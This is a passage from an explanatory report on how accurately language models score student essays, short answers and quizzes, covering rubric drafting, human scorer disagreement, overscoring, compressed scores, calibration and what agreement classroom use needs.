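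Wu and colleagues had Mixtral write such rules for 12 questions and used another language model to compare the meaning of Mixtral's rules with that of the human rules. The match score in the table, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of Mixtral's rules that matched a human rule and the share of human rules that Mixtral covered. Mixtral then used each set of rules to score 100 answers per question.

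| Rules used for scoring | Match with human rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% |
| Human rules | 1.00 | 50% |
| Mixtral's, after seeing rules for one other question | 0.58 | 49% |
| Mixtral's, after seeing rules for 11 other questions | 0.66 | 49% |
| The same, plus the general human rubric | 0.75 | 55% |
| Rules for 11 other questions, plus scored answers | 0.35 | 48% |

Some of the mismatches were harmless. In one, the human rule was that air particles in a ball move faster when it is warm, while Mixtral's was that they move more slowly when it is cold. The physics is equivalent, although Wu and colleagues point out that a student who can explain one case may not understand the other.

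The scored answers caused a more serious problem. After seeing up to five of them, Mixtral often wrote rules that only listed what an answer should mention, such as "the kinetic energy of the water molecules before and after heating". This rule does not require the student to explain how heating changes the particles' motion. Wu and colleagues call this a shortcut, because students who use the right words usually understand the idea too. If students learned that the words were enough, they could earn the points without understanding the idea.

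The shortcut barely shows in the accuracy figures. When Mixtral saw scored answers before writing its rules, the rules were much less like the human ones, but accuracy fell by only 1 percentage point. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between how closely the rules matched the human ones and how accurate the scoring was, but this is a rank correlation across only six averages. Apart from the best set, all the rules, including the human ones, gave an accuracy between 48 and 50 percent. These figures are poor, because the test answers were evenly divided among two or three levels and guessing would have been right at least a third of the time.

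A teacher who uses a model to draft a rubric should therefore read its rules. Comparing the resulting scores with a few human scores could easily miss a rule that rewards keywords. The experiment used one older model, and newer models may write better rules, but teachers would still need to read them.

### What a detailed rubric rewards

Counting words would be the easiest way to get perfect agreement on a retelling, but students could raise their scores by padding, a criticism Henkel and colleagues mention in their review of scoring methods. A more sensible option is to list the story's events and give points for each one. This helps scorers agree, but every story needs its own list, and a student who understands why a shepherd in the story needed help may score lower than one who remembers more incidents.

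*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) shows how a detailed rubric can favour some qualities over others. Three students of Korean language and literature scored 24 essays by AI models and six by school students, using 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays scored 18 points higher on average, with more points for organisation and formal features. The students' essays had the highest average, or tied for it, on two criteria for creativity and one for natural Korean phrasing. The three readers also agreed poorly on these criteria.

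A developer could improve agreement by removing those three criteria or giving them less weight, but the rubric would then leave out or play down the qualities in which the students did best. The study's six student essays are too few to show how common this pattern is, but they show why higher agreement after a rubric change isn't always an improvement.

A list of events leaves out little of importance when a teacher wants to know whether students followed the plot, but it leaves out most of what the teacher cares about when the aim is to teach expressive writing. In that case, it would be better to keep the vague criteria and accept lower agreement on them, perhaps scoring them separately so that the uncertainty doesn't affect the other scores.

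### Settling on one score

Careful people will disagree about some answers even with a good rubric. One response is to choose a single score, as testing programmes do when an expert resolves a disagreement. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a version of this for evaluating AI systems' responses. A senior expert decides each disputed case, and the team uses patterns in the disagreements to improve the scoring rules. If a disagreement persists, a larger group of experts decides.

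A test usually has to give each student one score, and that score would be unfair if it depended on who read the answer. An expert's decision also sets a precedent for similar answers. If an expert decided that students should not lose points for calling Lucy "a girl", other scorers could follow that rule, and developers could include it in a model's prompt.

The disadvantage is that the final score doesn't show how close the decision was. A model that gives a disputed retelling a 1 when the expert chose a 2 looks as wrong as one that mis-scores a retelling everyone agreed on.

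### Keeping the spread of scores

The other response is to keep all the human scores and compare the model's output with their distribution. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) discusses this approach, which treats disagreement as information rather than a problem to minimise. If two people gave a retelling a 1 and one gave it a 2, a model could learn that both scores are possible but a 1 is more likely. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that models trained this way track human uncertainty better than models trained on a single label.

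In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) add that a spread of scores can be misleading if each person may choose only one score. Suppose two teachers both think a retelling could reasonably get a 1 or a 2. If one picks 1 and the other picks 2, they seem to disagree although their judgments are the same. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting people select every score they consider reasonable.

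Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models that rated whether online comments were toxic. The model ranked best by a common validation method performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. The size of the effect may differ for school scores, but a school that compares models using only resolved scores could also choose a worse model.

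A simpler option is to accept any score within the human range. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that models' scores for Estonian essays always stayed within that range. This avoids penalising a model for a fair reading, but the test gets easier as human scorers disagree more. If three people score an answer 0, 1 and 2 on a three-level scale, any score the model gives is accepted.

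*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) offers a better compromise, which is to count errors more heavily when human scorers agree. Under this method, the 11 retellings where the models differed from unanimous human scorers would count more than the 16 where the human scorers disagreed with each other.

Keeping the spread of scores requires several people to score each answer, and three scores give only a rough idea of what a larger group would think. The spread also doesn't show whether a minority score is a fair reading or a mistake. Asking scorers to reconsider the answer or explain their scores would help to separate the two, but would take more time.

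A testing programme can combine the two approaches by recording each scorer's independent score before an expert chooses the final one. The student then gets a single result, and developers can still see whether the model's errors occur on answers that human scorers agreed on or disagreed on.

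## Overscoring and underscoring

A model overscores when it gives answers higher scores than human scorers do, and underscores when it gives them lower ones. Gemini gave the story retellings higher scores than Claude did, and research on other student work also shows no common direction. The same model can overscore with one prompt and underscore with another. QWK is not very sensitive to consistent overscoring or underscoring, so detecting either requires examining the errors directly.

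### Essays and short answers

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays out of 100. When the models received only an essay and the rubric, ChatGPT-4o's average was 1.2 marks above the human average, a difference that could easily be chance, and GPT-5.1's was 3.6 below it. When they marked the essays one after another in the same chat, both averaged about 7 marks above. Kay and colleagues suspect that marks drifted upwards as the chat went on, but they did not check. These results are more mixed than the description in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026), which says ChatGPT usually gave higher average marks than people.

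The article also mentions a 40-mark gap between an AI mark and a human one on a single criterion, organisation. Overall marks for the same essay never differed by more than 24.

By contrast, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, by Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, found underscoring in psychology. The paper compared model and staff marks for 761 assignments from three British universities. At each university, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all gave lower average marks than staff did.

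The clearest evidence for short answers is also of underscoring. In *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation*, Jade and Yartsev (2025) used 557 answers from a postgraduate medical course. ChatGPT's scores averaged 1.34 points out of 10 lower than the human grader's, and it was less likely to give full marks. More than 60 percent of its scores differed from the human score by over a point. Jade and Yartsev call the model ChatGPT-4o but give the technical name of an older one, GPT-4 Turbo.

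Other short-answer results show both overscoring and underscoring. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the weakest biology answers about anaemia far too high, while the models in Sapkota and Murshed's study scored mathematics answers too low when the prompt told them to be strict.

Results for school and language-learner essays are just as mixed. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models on nearly 40,000 essays. The best of them, Llama 3.1 70B, showed little bias on overall quality when it had the full rubric, but scored grammar about a point too low. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) covers 18 newer models, 12 of which scored below human raters on average. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that six GPT and Llama models generally scored one set of essays too low, while Llama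 2 scored another set too high.

| Study | Student work | Model | Average machine score minus average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade and Yartsev | Short medical answers | ChatGPT-4o | −1.34 out of 10 |
| Kay and colleagues | Bioscience essays | ChatGPT-4o | +1.2 to +7.1 out of 100, depending on the prompt |
| Kay and colleagues | Bioscience essays | GPT-5.1 Instant | −3.6 to +7.3 out of 100, depending on the prompt |
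| Corsi and colleagues | Psychology assignments | GPT-5.4 | −2.6 to −2.9 out of 100, depending on the university |
| Corsi and colleagues | Psychology assignments | Claude Opus 4.6 | −3.4 to −4.2 out of 100 |
| Corsi and colleagues | Psychology assignments | Gemini 3 Flash | −0.8 to −1.8 out of 100 |
| Kucia and colleagues | School essays, overall quality | Llama 3.1 70B | −0.05 or −0.39 on a 1–6 scale, depending on the prompt |
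| Kucia and colleagues | English learners' essays, grammar | Llama 3.1 70B | −0.95 or −1.04 on a 1–5 scale |
| *Close in Order, Off in Scale* | Essays | 18 models | −0.49 to +0.28, with a top score of 6 |

Closely related models can also differ in how their scores compare with human scores. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.04 points below human raters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.28 points above them.

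Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 earlier studies in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97. Their review can't settle whether models score too high or too low, because it mainly collected QWKs and correlations, and neither statistic shows the direction of disagreement.

### Telling bias from noise

Many studies report that models overscore weak answers and underscore strong ones. Any scorer that makes mistakes would show some of this pattern, because an answer that deserves a zero can only be misjudged too high, and one that deserves the top score can only be misjudged too low.

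The lemonade answers show how large this effect can be. The table compares the original machine with an invented, unbiased one. The unbiased machine scores 13 of the 100 answers too high and 13 too low, and gives each score exactly as often as the person does.

| Human score | Answers | Average error, original machine | Average error, unbiased machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | +0.40 | +0.27 |
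| 1 | 40 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| All | 100 | +0.17 | 0 |

The unbiased machine seems to overscore weak students and underscore strong ones, though its errors are random. Its QWK is 0.73, almost the same as the original machine's 0.74. The evidence that the original machine overscores comes from its overall average and from the answers that the person scored 1, where a mistake could go either way. The original machine made 12 mistakes on those answers, and 10 were too high.

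The pattern is different when the answers are grouped by the machine's score. On average, the original machine's scores of 0 were 0.09 points below the person's, and its scores of 2 were 0.36 points above. The person gave a lower score to 12 of the 39 answers that the machine scored 2, so a teacher who sees only the machine's scores should be most suspicious of full marks.

When GPT-4o scored the retellings with the three-level rubric, its average error was +0.06 on bad retellings, −0.19 on mediocre ones and −0.75 on good ones. All three of its mistakes on mediocre retellings were too low. This may mean it scores them harshly, but three mistakes are too few to rule out chance.

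Noise may also have contributed to the gap in the medical answers. If the human grader gave many of them full or nearly full marks, ChatGPT's random errors would mostly have lowered the scores. Jade and Yartsev don't break down the errors by human score, and they had only one grader, who may have been generous.

### Compressed scores

On the psychology assignments, whether the models overscored or underscored depended heavily on the human mark. A mark of 70 or more earns a First, the highest class of British degree.

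| Human mark | Average machine mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or above | −11.9 |

Errors in the human marks can explain some of this pattern. A marker who gave an assignment 45 may have been unusually harsh, in which case a second marker would probably give it more. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research in which two psychology markers' marks correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. The limits of the scale can't explain the pattern, because the scale extends well below 50 and well above 70.

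Suppose the correlation between two markers' marks was 0.7. If one marker gave an assignment 45, a second marker would give it about 51 on average, and the models would give it about 56. If the first marker gave an assignment 75, a second marker would give it about 72 and the models about 64. Human error could therefore account for about half of the apparent overscoring of weak work and a third of the underscoring of strong work. The real shares may be smaller, because the universities moderated the marks, which should have removed some errors.

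The spread of the marks is better evidence that the models avoided extremes. With a correlation of 0.7 between markers, a machine that gave every assignment its true mark would produce about 84 percent of the spread of the human marks. The models produced 46 to 83 percent, depending on the model and university. This narrowing, called compression, can occur even when the average model and human scores match. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Kimi-K2.6 averaged only 0.01 points below human raters but compressed its scores like the other models. Across all 18 models, 97 percent of scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 percent of human scores.

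Kay and colleagues report the most extreme compression. Their statistical model predicts that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that a person marked 50, and about 67 to one that a person marked 80. Two features of the study probably exaggerate this. The team chose the 50 essays from a pool of 450 to cover a wide range of marks, and each had a single marker, so the sample would have included some unusually harsh and generous marks. The prediction also draws on marks for seven separate criteria, and may understate how well ChatGPT could distinguish between whole essays. Even so, human error alone would not make ChatGPT's marks barely rise with the human marks unless the human marks were nearly worthless.

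Kay and colleagues suggest that rubrics may be partly to blame. Experienced markers understand words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding", but these words tell a model little about what to look for in an essay. Jade and Yartsev's results fit this idea, since ChatGPT agreed most with the grader on checklist items, such as naming four ways to give a patient oxygen, and least on items that asked for a judgement about evidence. It also fits that GPT-5.2 scored complete biology answers almost perfectly using a rubric that gave a point for each idea.

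But a more detailed rubric doesn't always help. Corsi and colleagues tried each model with no rubric, a short summary of the grade boundaries, and the university's full rubric. The full rubric didn't make any model more accurate, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. University rubrics tend to rely on the kind of wording that Kay and colleagues criticise, so a rubric with more concrete descriptions might do better, though neither team tested one.

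### Keywords and missing reasoning

One proposed cause of overscoring is that models give credit for the right words. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) points out that an answer can share words with a reference answer and still get the relationship between the ideas wrong. A student might write that "water vapour in the lemonade turns to liquid and passes through the cold glass", which uses most of the rubric's vocabulary but gets the source of the water wrong.

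Relying on wording can also make a model score too harshly, because a correct answer may use none of the expected words. Jade and Yartsev suspect, but did not test, that ChatGPT treated "PEEP titration" and "PEEP optimization", two similar terms for adjusting the pressure from a ventilator, as different. A simple test of whether a model relies on wording would be to give it pairs of answers that use the same words, one with the correct explanation and one with the causes reversed, and count how often both earn the point.

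Another possible cause is that models fill in reasoning that students left out. The physics and biology studies conflict on whether models do this more than people. In the medical course, the human grader may have filled in the gaps instead. Jade and Yartsev suggest that an expert might reward good reasoning in an incomplete answer, or accept several approaches where doctors disagree. ChatGPT would then look harsh because it followed the rubric more literally.

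A model's scores may also depend on what it has to compare an answer with. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), which is about answers written by AI models, cites research in which models without a reference answer tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Models that have only a reference answer can instead give low scores to correct answers that the reference doesn't include. If the same is true of student work, a teacher who adds one reference answer to the prompt could make a lenient model harsh.

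### Fluency, grammar and length

There is better evidence that models respond to the surface of the writing. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and length. These features and the university together explained 32 to 37 percent of the variation in each model's marks but only 11 percent of the variation in human marks. Errors in human marks account for only part of this gap. If 70 percent of the variation in human marks reflected real differences between assignments, the features and university would still explain only about 16 percent of those differences. Sentence complexity and readability predicted the models' marks but had no detectable relation to the human marks.

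These are correlations, so they don't prove that complex sentences caused the higher marks. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the cause more directly by changing the writing style of answers. The changes biased Llama's and Qwen's scores on essays but not on mathematics or programming. The mathematics result is weak evidence that content protects against this bias, because both models gave nearly perfect scores to most mathematics answers, whatever the style. This left little room for style to raise a score, and the models barely distinguished good answers from bad ones.

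A model that rewards polished writing tends to underscore students whose ideas are better than their English. This would explain why Llama 3.1 70B, when given the shorter of two prompts, scored English learners' essays about a point too low on both grammar and conventions but only 0.12 points too low on cohesion. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters lower their expectations for learners, whereas the prompt didn't identify the writers as learners. Mathew and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read the essays on which models and people differed most. People gave top scores to well-developed essays with small spelling or punctuation mistakes, while the models took points off and mentioned the mistakes in their feedback.

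Mathew and colleagues found short, thin essays that people scored very low but models often scored slightly higher, with comments that the student had at least addressed the question. This is the main evidence that models overscore underdeveloped writing, but it comes from reading selected examples rather than from a controlled comparison.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the essays that models overscored most had a median length of 236 words, and those they underscored most had a median of 674, compared with 340 for the whole sample. Compression of scores towards the middle would produce some of this pattern even if a model ignored length. Human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores, so pulling every score towards the middle generally raises the scores of short essays and lowers those of long ones.

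Length also seems to affect models' scores less than human scores on some tasks. For the school essays in Kucia and colleagues' study, length correlated with human scores at 0.71 and with Llama 3.1 70B's scores at 0.47. The human scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Longer essays often have more developed arguments, but raters may also give credit for length itself, and a model that didn't would appear to overscore short essays. For the English learners' essays, the model's scores correlated more strongly with length (0.33) than the human scores did (0.18).

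### Adjusting scores to a human-scored sample

If a model's average is too high or too low, the simplest remedy is to have people score a sample and then shift all the model's scores by the average gap. Corsi and colleagues calculated the shift from one part of their data and tested it on the rest. Adding 3.9 to each of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 marks and raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. Gemini, which had the smallest gap, didn't reliably improve.

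The gain can be much larger when a model is consistently harsh. With the shorter prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's grammar scores had a QWK of 0.20. Judging by the published averages and spreads, removing the 1.04-point gap would raise this to about 0.49, though the model would be no better at telling which students had better grammar.

Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating the gap from a small sample. For the English learners' essays, their method usually detected a gap with five essays, although other combinations of model, prompt and essay set needed up to 1,460. But five essays are far too few to determine how much to correct the scores. The errors in Llama's grammar scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so an estimate from five essays could easily be wrong by half a point. Getting within 0.1 points would take about 150 essays. If every score was wrong and each error was equally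 likely to go up or down, a scorer with no bias would also err in the same direction on all five essays about 6 percent of the time.

Shifting every score by the same amount can't correct compression, and it can make the errors at one end of the scale worse. Claude overscored the weakest psychology assignments even though its average was too low, so adding 3.9 marks to every assignment moved the weakest ones further from their human marks. In the lemonade example, subtracting 0.17 points from every score would underscore the best answers slightly more.

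Corsi and colleagues therefore tried stretching the marks to match the human spread as well. Claude's QWK rose further, to 0.49, but its average error went back up to 7.6 marks, because stretching enlarges every mistake along with every real difference in quality. A scorer that can't judge quality well makes smaller errors on average by staying near the middle. Its squared error is smallest when its spread equals the human spread multiplied by its correlation with the human marks. At Manchester Metropolitan University, the three models' combined marks had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with human marks, and their spread was already about half the human spread. Stretching those marks gives excellent students a chance of a First, but many Firsts will go to the wrong students.

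A school also has to estimate the gap again if its set-up changes. Marking the bioscience essays in a single chat changed GPT-5.1's average by 11 marks.

### Changing the prompt or adding examples

A teacher could instead tell the model to be more generous or use the whole scale. Corsi and colleagues tested an instruction to avoid compressing marks into the middle. The instruction improved none of the three models, increased Claude's errors and further lowered two models' averages, which were already too low. Telling the models how common each grade was worked better, reducing the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini. However, this information didn't make GPT-5.4 more accurate and lowered its marks by a further 0.9.

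Telling a model how strict to be probably affects the average score it gives. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a model told to be "strict" scored AI-written essay answers to a finance exam 5.6 points lower than people did. The study had no milder prompt for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from that word. The lenient prompt in Sapkota and Murshed's study raised scores, but it also worsened Gemini's ranking of students.

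Giving models examples of scored work has had disappointing results so far. Mathew and colleagues added two example essays with their human scores, which helped modestly for some models and essay sets and not at all for others. Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT human marks, with or without the markers' feedback, and its overall averages were still 2 to 5 marks too high. With the physics answers, a single example that had earned full marks seems to have made GPT-4o withhold partial credit.

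None of these experiments used examples chosen to show the boundary between one score and the next. For the lemonade question, two such examples might be "the moisture sticks to the glass", with a score of 1, and "the moisture in the air cools on the glass and turns to water", with a score of 2. This pair should help more than an obviously perfect answer because it shows the model what earns the second point. But it covers only one kind of borderline answer, so a teacher would need to test the new prompt on other answers and count the errors in each direction. Correcting the model's leniency on "sticks" could make it too strict elsewhere.

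Using several models is a less promising remedy. Averaging the three models' marks for the psychology assignments was no more accurate than using the best single model. All three erred in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments, compared with the 19 percent expected if their errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared bias. Human error may explain part of the pattern, since three accurate models would all seem too generous if the human marker had been too harsh. But all three also spread their marks less widely than human markers did, and averaging can't correct that.

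### Checking groups of students

An adjustment based on all students can leave some groups' scores too high or too low. If a fifth of students are English learners, and a model scores them one point too low for grammar but scores everyone else accurately, the average score is 0.2 points too low. Adding 0.2 to every score would leave the learners 0.8 points too low and everyone else 0.2 points too high. Corsi and colleagues warn that rewarding features of language could favour students from certain backgrounds, but they did not compare marks by group.

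Comparing the average gap for each group can suggest unfairness where there is none. Suppose the original machine from the lemonade example scores two groups of 100 students, and its average error at each score level is the same in both groups.

| Group | Human scores of 0, 1 and 2 | Average machine score minus average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly weak answers | 50, 40, 10 | +0.27 |
| Mostly strong answers | 10, 40, 50 | +0.07 |

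The machine seems to favour the weaker group, although it treats answers with the same human score alike. A better check compares students from different groups whose answers received the same human score, but this can also mislead. An answer that a human scored 1 is more likely to deserve a 2 if it comes from a stronger group than from a weaker one, so the machine may appear to overscore the stronger group when its higher scores are correct. Having two people score each answer in the sample makes this less likely. A sample that is large enough for the whole school may still contain too few students from a small group.

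## Classroom quizzes: how much agreement formative use needs

A teacher who gives 30 students a quiz with five written questions has 150 answers to read. Because the stakes are low, a model could be worth using even if it made more mistakes than would be acceptable on a state test. The acceptable number of mistakes depends on what the teacher does with the scores.

### Reading quizzes in Ghana

Henkel, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions?*, ran an early test of this use. They assessed 162 students in Ghana, of whom 130 could read well enough to answer written questions about a short story. The students wrote 768 answers, and 48 of them gave another 300 aloud. Two people scored every answer, once as correct or incorrect and once on a three-level scale that allowed partial credit, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4 received the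 story, the question, a few lines of instructions and some examples.

Most of the questions asked for a fact from the story, but some answers still divided the scorers. One question asked why the animals in a flood were trying to climb to the treetops. A student wrote "the river worth reach the high branches", probably meaning "won't". Two scorers accepted this and one rejected it. On the three-level scale, the two who accepted it gave it only partial credit.

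| Scale | GPT-4 and final human score | Human scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels (QWK) | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Two levels (kappa) | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The QWK of 0.92 is excellent, but GPT-4 recognised only 39 percent of the partly correct answers. This barely lowered QWK because only about a tenth of the answers seem to have been partly correct. On the two-level scale, GPT-4 was strict, rejecting about 8 percent of the right answers and accepting only 1 percent of the wrong ones.

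Those rates imply about 60 wrong scores, yet the paper counts only 26 when it compares errors by gender and home language. A later paper by the same team reports a kappa of 0.95 for GPT-4 on this task, which is consistent with 26 errors. The team may therefore have scored the answers more than once and mixed the results. GPT-4 did well by either count, but the comparison between groups is weak because only two of the 26 errors involved students who spoke English at home.

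### Science and history quizzes

Henkel, Boxer and colleagues (2024) used harder answers in *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* They took 1,710 answers to 12 science and history questions from Carousel, a British quiz platform for students aged 5 to 18. They left out blank answers and any that exactly matched the model answer, so agreement on a complete quiz would be higher. Two subject teachers scored each answer as correct or incorrect, and a third settled disagreements.

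The two teachers agreed on 87 percent of the answers (kappa 0.75). GPT-4 matched the final score on 85 percent (kappa 0.70), which Henkel and colleagues describe as close to human performance. But the final score contains less error than one teacher's score, so the two kappas aren't comparable. If the teachers made mistakes independently and each was right about 93 percent of the time, they would agree on 87 percent of the answers (0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87). On that assumption, GPT-4's error rate of 15 percent was roughly twice a teacher's 7 percent.

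The model rejected about 15 percent of the right answers and accepted about 14 percent of the wrong ones. GPT-3.5, an older model, rejected half of the right answers.

Error rates were similar in a university bioinformatics course. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models matched teaching assistants on 85 to 90 percent of scoring decisions across 36 questions, and that most models were neither harsh nor lenient overall on open-ended questions. All these models are now old, and the 2026 models that matched GCSE examiners would probably do better on quizzes.

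### From wrong scores to wrong estimates of mastery

*Learning to Love LLMs for Answer Interpretation* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2025) examined how scoring errors in mathematics affect software's assessments of students. It used about 53,000 answers from Rori, a tutor that students in several African countries use through WhatsApp. Most answers are a number or an expression, but students write them in many ways. When asked to fill in the missing number in "_/15", one student sent "2/15" instead of "2", and the tutor's software rejected it.

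The team compared several ways of scoring 4,463 of the harder answers. Checking only whether an answer matched the expected text gave the correct score 79 percent of the time. A conventional program that also recognised equivalent expressions was right 96 percent of the time, and GPT-4 was right 97 percent when told to reason step by step. GPT-4 could make strange mistakes, such as rejecting a correct multiple-choice answer because it had misread the place value of a digit, even though the prompt included the expected answer.

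The team then entered the scores into Bayesian knowledge tracing, a standard way to estimate whether a student has learned a skill. It starts with a 40 percent chance that the student knows the skill and adjusts that estimate after every answer, allowing for lucky guesses and careless slips. The team counted a lesson as mastered if the final estimate was at least 90 percent. The simpler scoring method misjudged mastery for 165 of 2,388 students (6.9 percent), and GPT-4 did so for 61 (2.6 percent).

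The paper is inconsistent about which simpler method this was, but its description of the experiment mentions text matching. If it was text matching, the conventional program might have produced most of the improvement without a language model.

An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024), lists mastery estimates for six students in a lesson on writing decimals as fractions. One student's estimate was 13 percent with text matching and 91 percent with either GPT-4 or human scores. With the team's settings, three wrong answers give an estimate of 13 percent and three right answers give 91 percent. Rejecting one of three right answers would have left the estimate between 66 and 70 percent, well short of mastery.

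The errors also mostly affected students who were slow to learn the expected format and those working on lessons with several correct ways to write an answer. One student left two lessons partway through after the tutor had rejected correct answers, then began finishing lessons once the format was clearer. Henkel and colleagues can only presume that the scoring was the cause, but the explanation is plausible. An average error rate doesn't show whether a few students are getting most of the wrong scores.

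### Four standards for formative use

Researchers apply at least four different standards to scores like these, sometimes within the same paper.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, which used Massachusetts test answers, applies the 2012 threshold of 0.70 to classroom graders. The best argument for keeping this threshold is that a fixed minimum prevents a poor model from passing just because the human scorers were also poor. It also gives schools one number for comparing products.

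Kappa has a weakness here because it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If a model correctly scores 90 percent of the right answers and 90 percent of the wrong ones, its kappa is 0.80 when half of the class's answers are right but only 0.59 when nine in ten are. With a threshold between those values, the model would fail in the second case because most students had answered correctly.

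One standard is **matching human-human agreement**, which Henkel and colleagues use in the Ghana study and again with the Carousel quizzes. It appeals as fair because the alternative to a model is usually a teacher, and it would be odd to reject a model for errors that schools accept from teachers. As in Texas, though, the standard gets easier to meet when human scorers disagree more. On Carousel, teachers disagreed mostly about answers that left something out or added something wrong, and they may also have had different views on misspelled key terms. A department could agree on how to treat spelling in a short meeting, which would be better than letting the disagreement lower the standard for a model.

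One position is that lower agreement is acceptable because people can correct the errors. The Massachusetts study also takes this position, arguing that its grader suits formative work in mathematics and science, where "moderate scoring errors do not substantially compromise instructional utility", provided that teachers keep the final say. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes AI comments as a first pass for teachers to build on.

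The case for this is strongest when students would otherwise wait a long time for feedback. One English teacher in their pilot usually took two to three weeks to grade students' writing. Model scores that are right 85 percent of the time and arrive the same day may help a student more than teacher scores that are right 93 percent of the time but arrive after the class has moved on. However, this argument holds only if somebody finds the errors.

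The mathematics study evaluates scoring by the decisions it leads to, counting the students whose mastery the software misjudged. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) takes a similar approach to handwritten university exams. The AI's total scores correlated with human totals at 0.97 but averaged 0.68 marks higher. The paper concludes that the system can assist instructors but shouldn't replace them for students near a grade boundary, where a difference of that size could change the grade.

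This is the most defensible standard, because the same error rate can be harmless in one use and serious in another. It also takes the most work, because a school has to know what the scores will decide before it can test them, and teachers often use one quiz for several purposes.

### A mastery decision, worked through

Suppose a quiz has five questions, each scored right or wrong, and students move on to the next topic if they get at least four right. Two models score it. The balanced model wrongly scores 10 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. The lenient model never rejects a right answer but accepts 20 percent of wrong ones.

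If half of all answers are wrong, both models are 90 percent accurate and have a kappa of 0.80, but they affect students very differently.

| Answers actually right | Should pass? | Passed by the balanced model | Passed by the lenient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | No | 14% | 36% |
| 4 | Yes | 69% | 100% |
| 5 | Yes | 92% | 100% |

The lenient model passes the student with three right answers if it accepts at least one of the two wrong answers, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The balanced model can pass this student in two ways. It can accept at least one wrong answer and reject none of the right ones, which has a probability of 0.9³ × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.139. It can also reject one right answer and accept both wrong ones, a small chance that brings the total to 0.141.

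The balanced model's errors partly cancel out because some add a point and others take one away, while the lenient model's errors all add points. The difference is clearer on a longer quiz. When the lenient model does the scoring, a student who gets 75 percent of the questions right but needs 80 percent to pass still passes 67 percent of the time on a 20-question quiz and 58 percent of the time on a 100-question quiz. With the balanced model, the same student passes 11 percent of the time on the shorter quiz and less than 1 percent of the time on the longer one.

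The balanced model wrongly fails 31 percent of students with exactly four right answers. A longer quiz doesn't fully solve this, because a student with many right answers has more answers that could be wrongly marked incorrect than wrongly marked correct. Someone who answers 85 of 100 questions correctly will score 78 on average.

Which model is better therefore depends on what happens to students who fall short. If they only do a few more practice questions, the balanced model's mistakes waste some time, while the lenient model's mistakes leave students unprepared for the next topic. If they miss an activity or are moved to a lower group, wrongly failing a student is worse than wrongly passing one.

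Unlike exact agreement and kappa, the standardized mean difference distinguishes these two models. It is 0 for the balanced model and 0.20 for the lenient one, which is above the usual limit of 0.15.

The same method makes the Carousel results easier to interpret. If all five answers were as difficult as the ones in that study, a student with four right answers would pass about 76 percent of the time with a typical teacher scoring and 57 percent of the time with GPT-4. That difference is large given how close their kappas are, at 0.75 for the teacher and 0.70 for GPT-4.

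Leniency may be a particular problem with the weakest answers. The Massachusetts team noticed that its models tended to inflate scores and avoid zeros, despite instructions against leniency. The team suggests that very low scores are unlikely in real classrooms. On a short quiz, though, a zero may be the most useful score for a teacher, because it identifies a student who has not understood the lesson at all.

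### What teachers and students thought

According to the abstract of the Massachusetts study, teachers and students strongly accepted the AI's comments but were sceptical of its scores. The evidence comes from an earlier pilot of the same company's product in Washington State in spring 2025. Tian and colleagues report that 19 teachers used its grading tool for 58 assignments with 936 student submissions.

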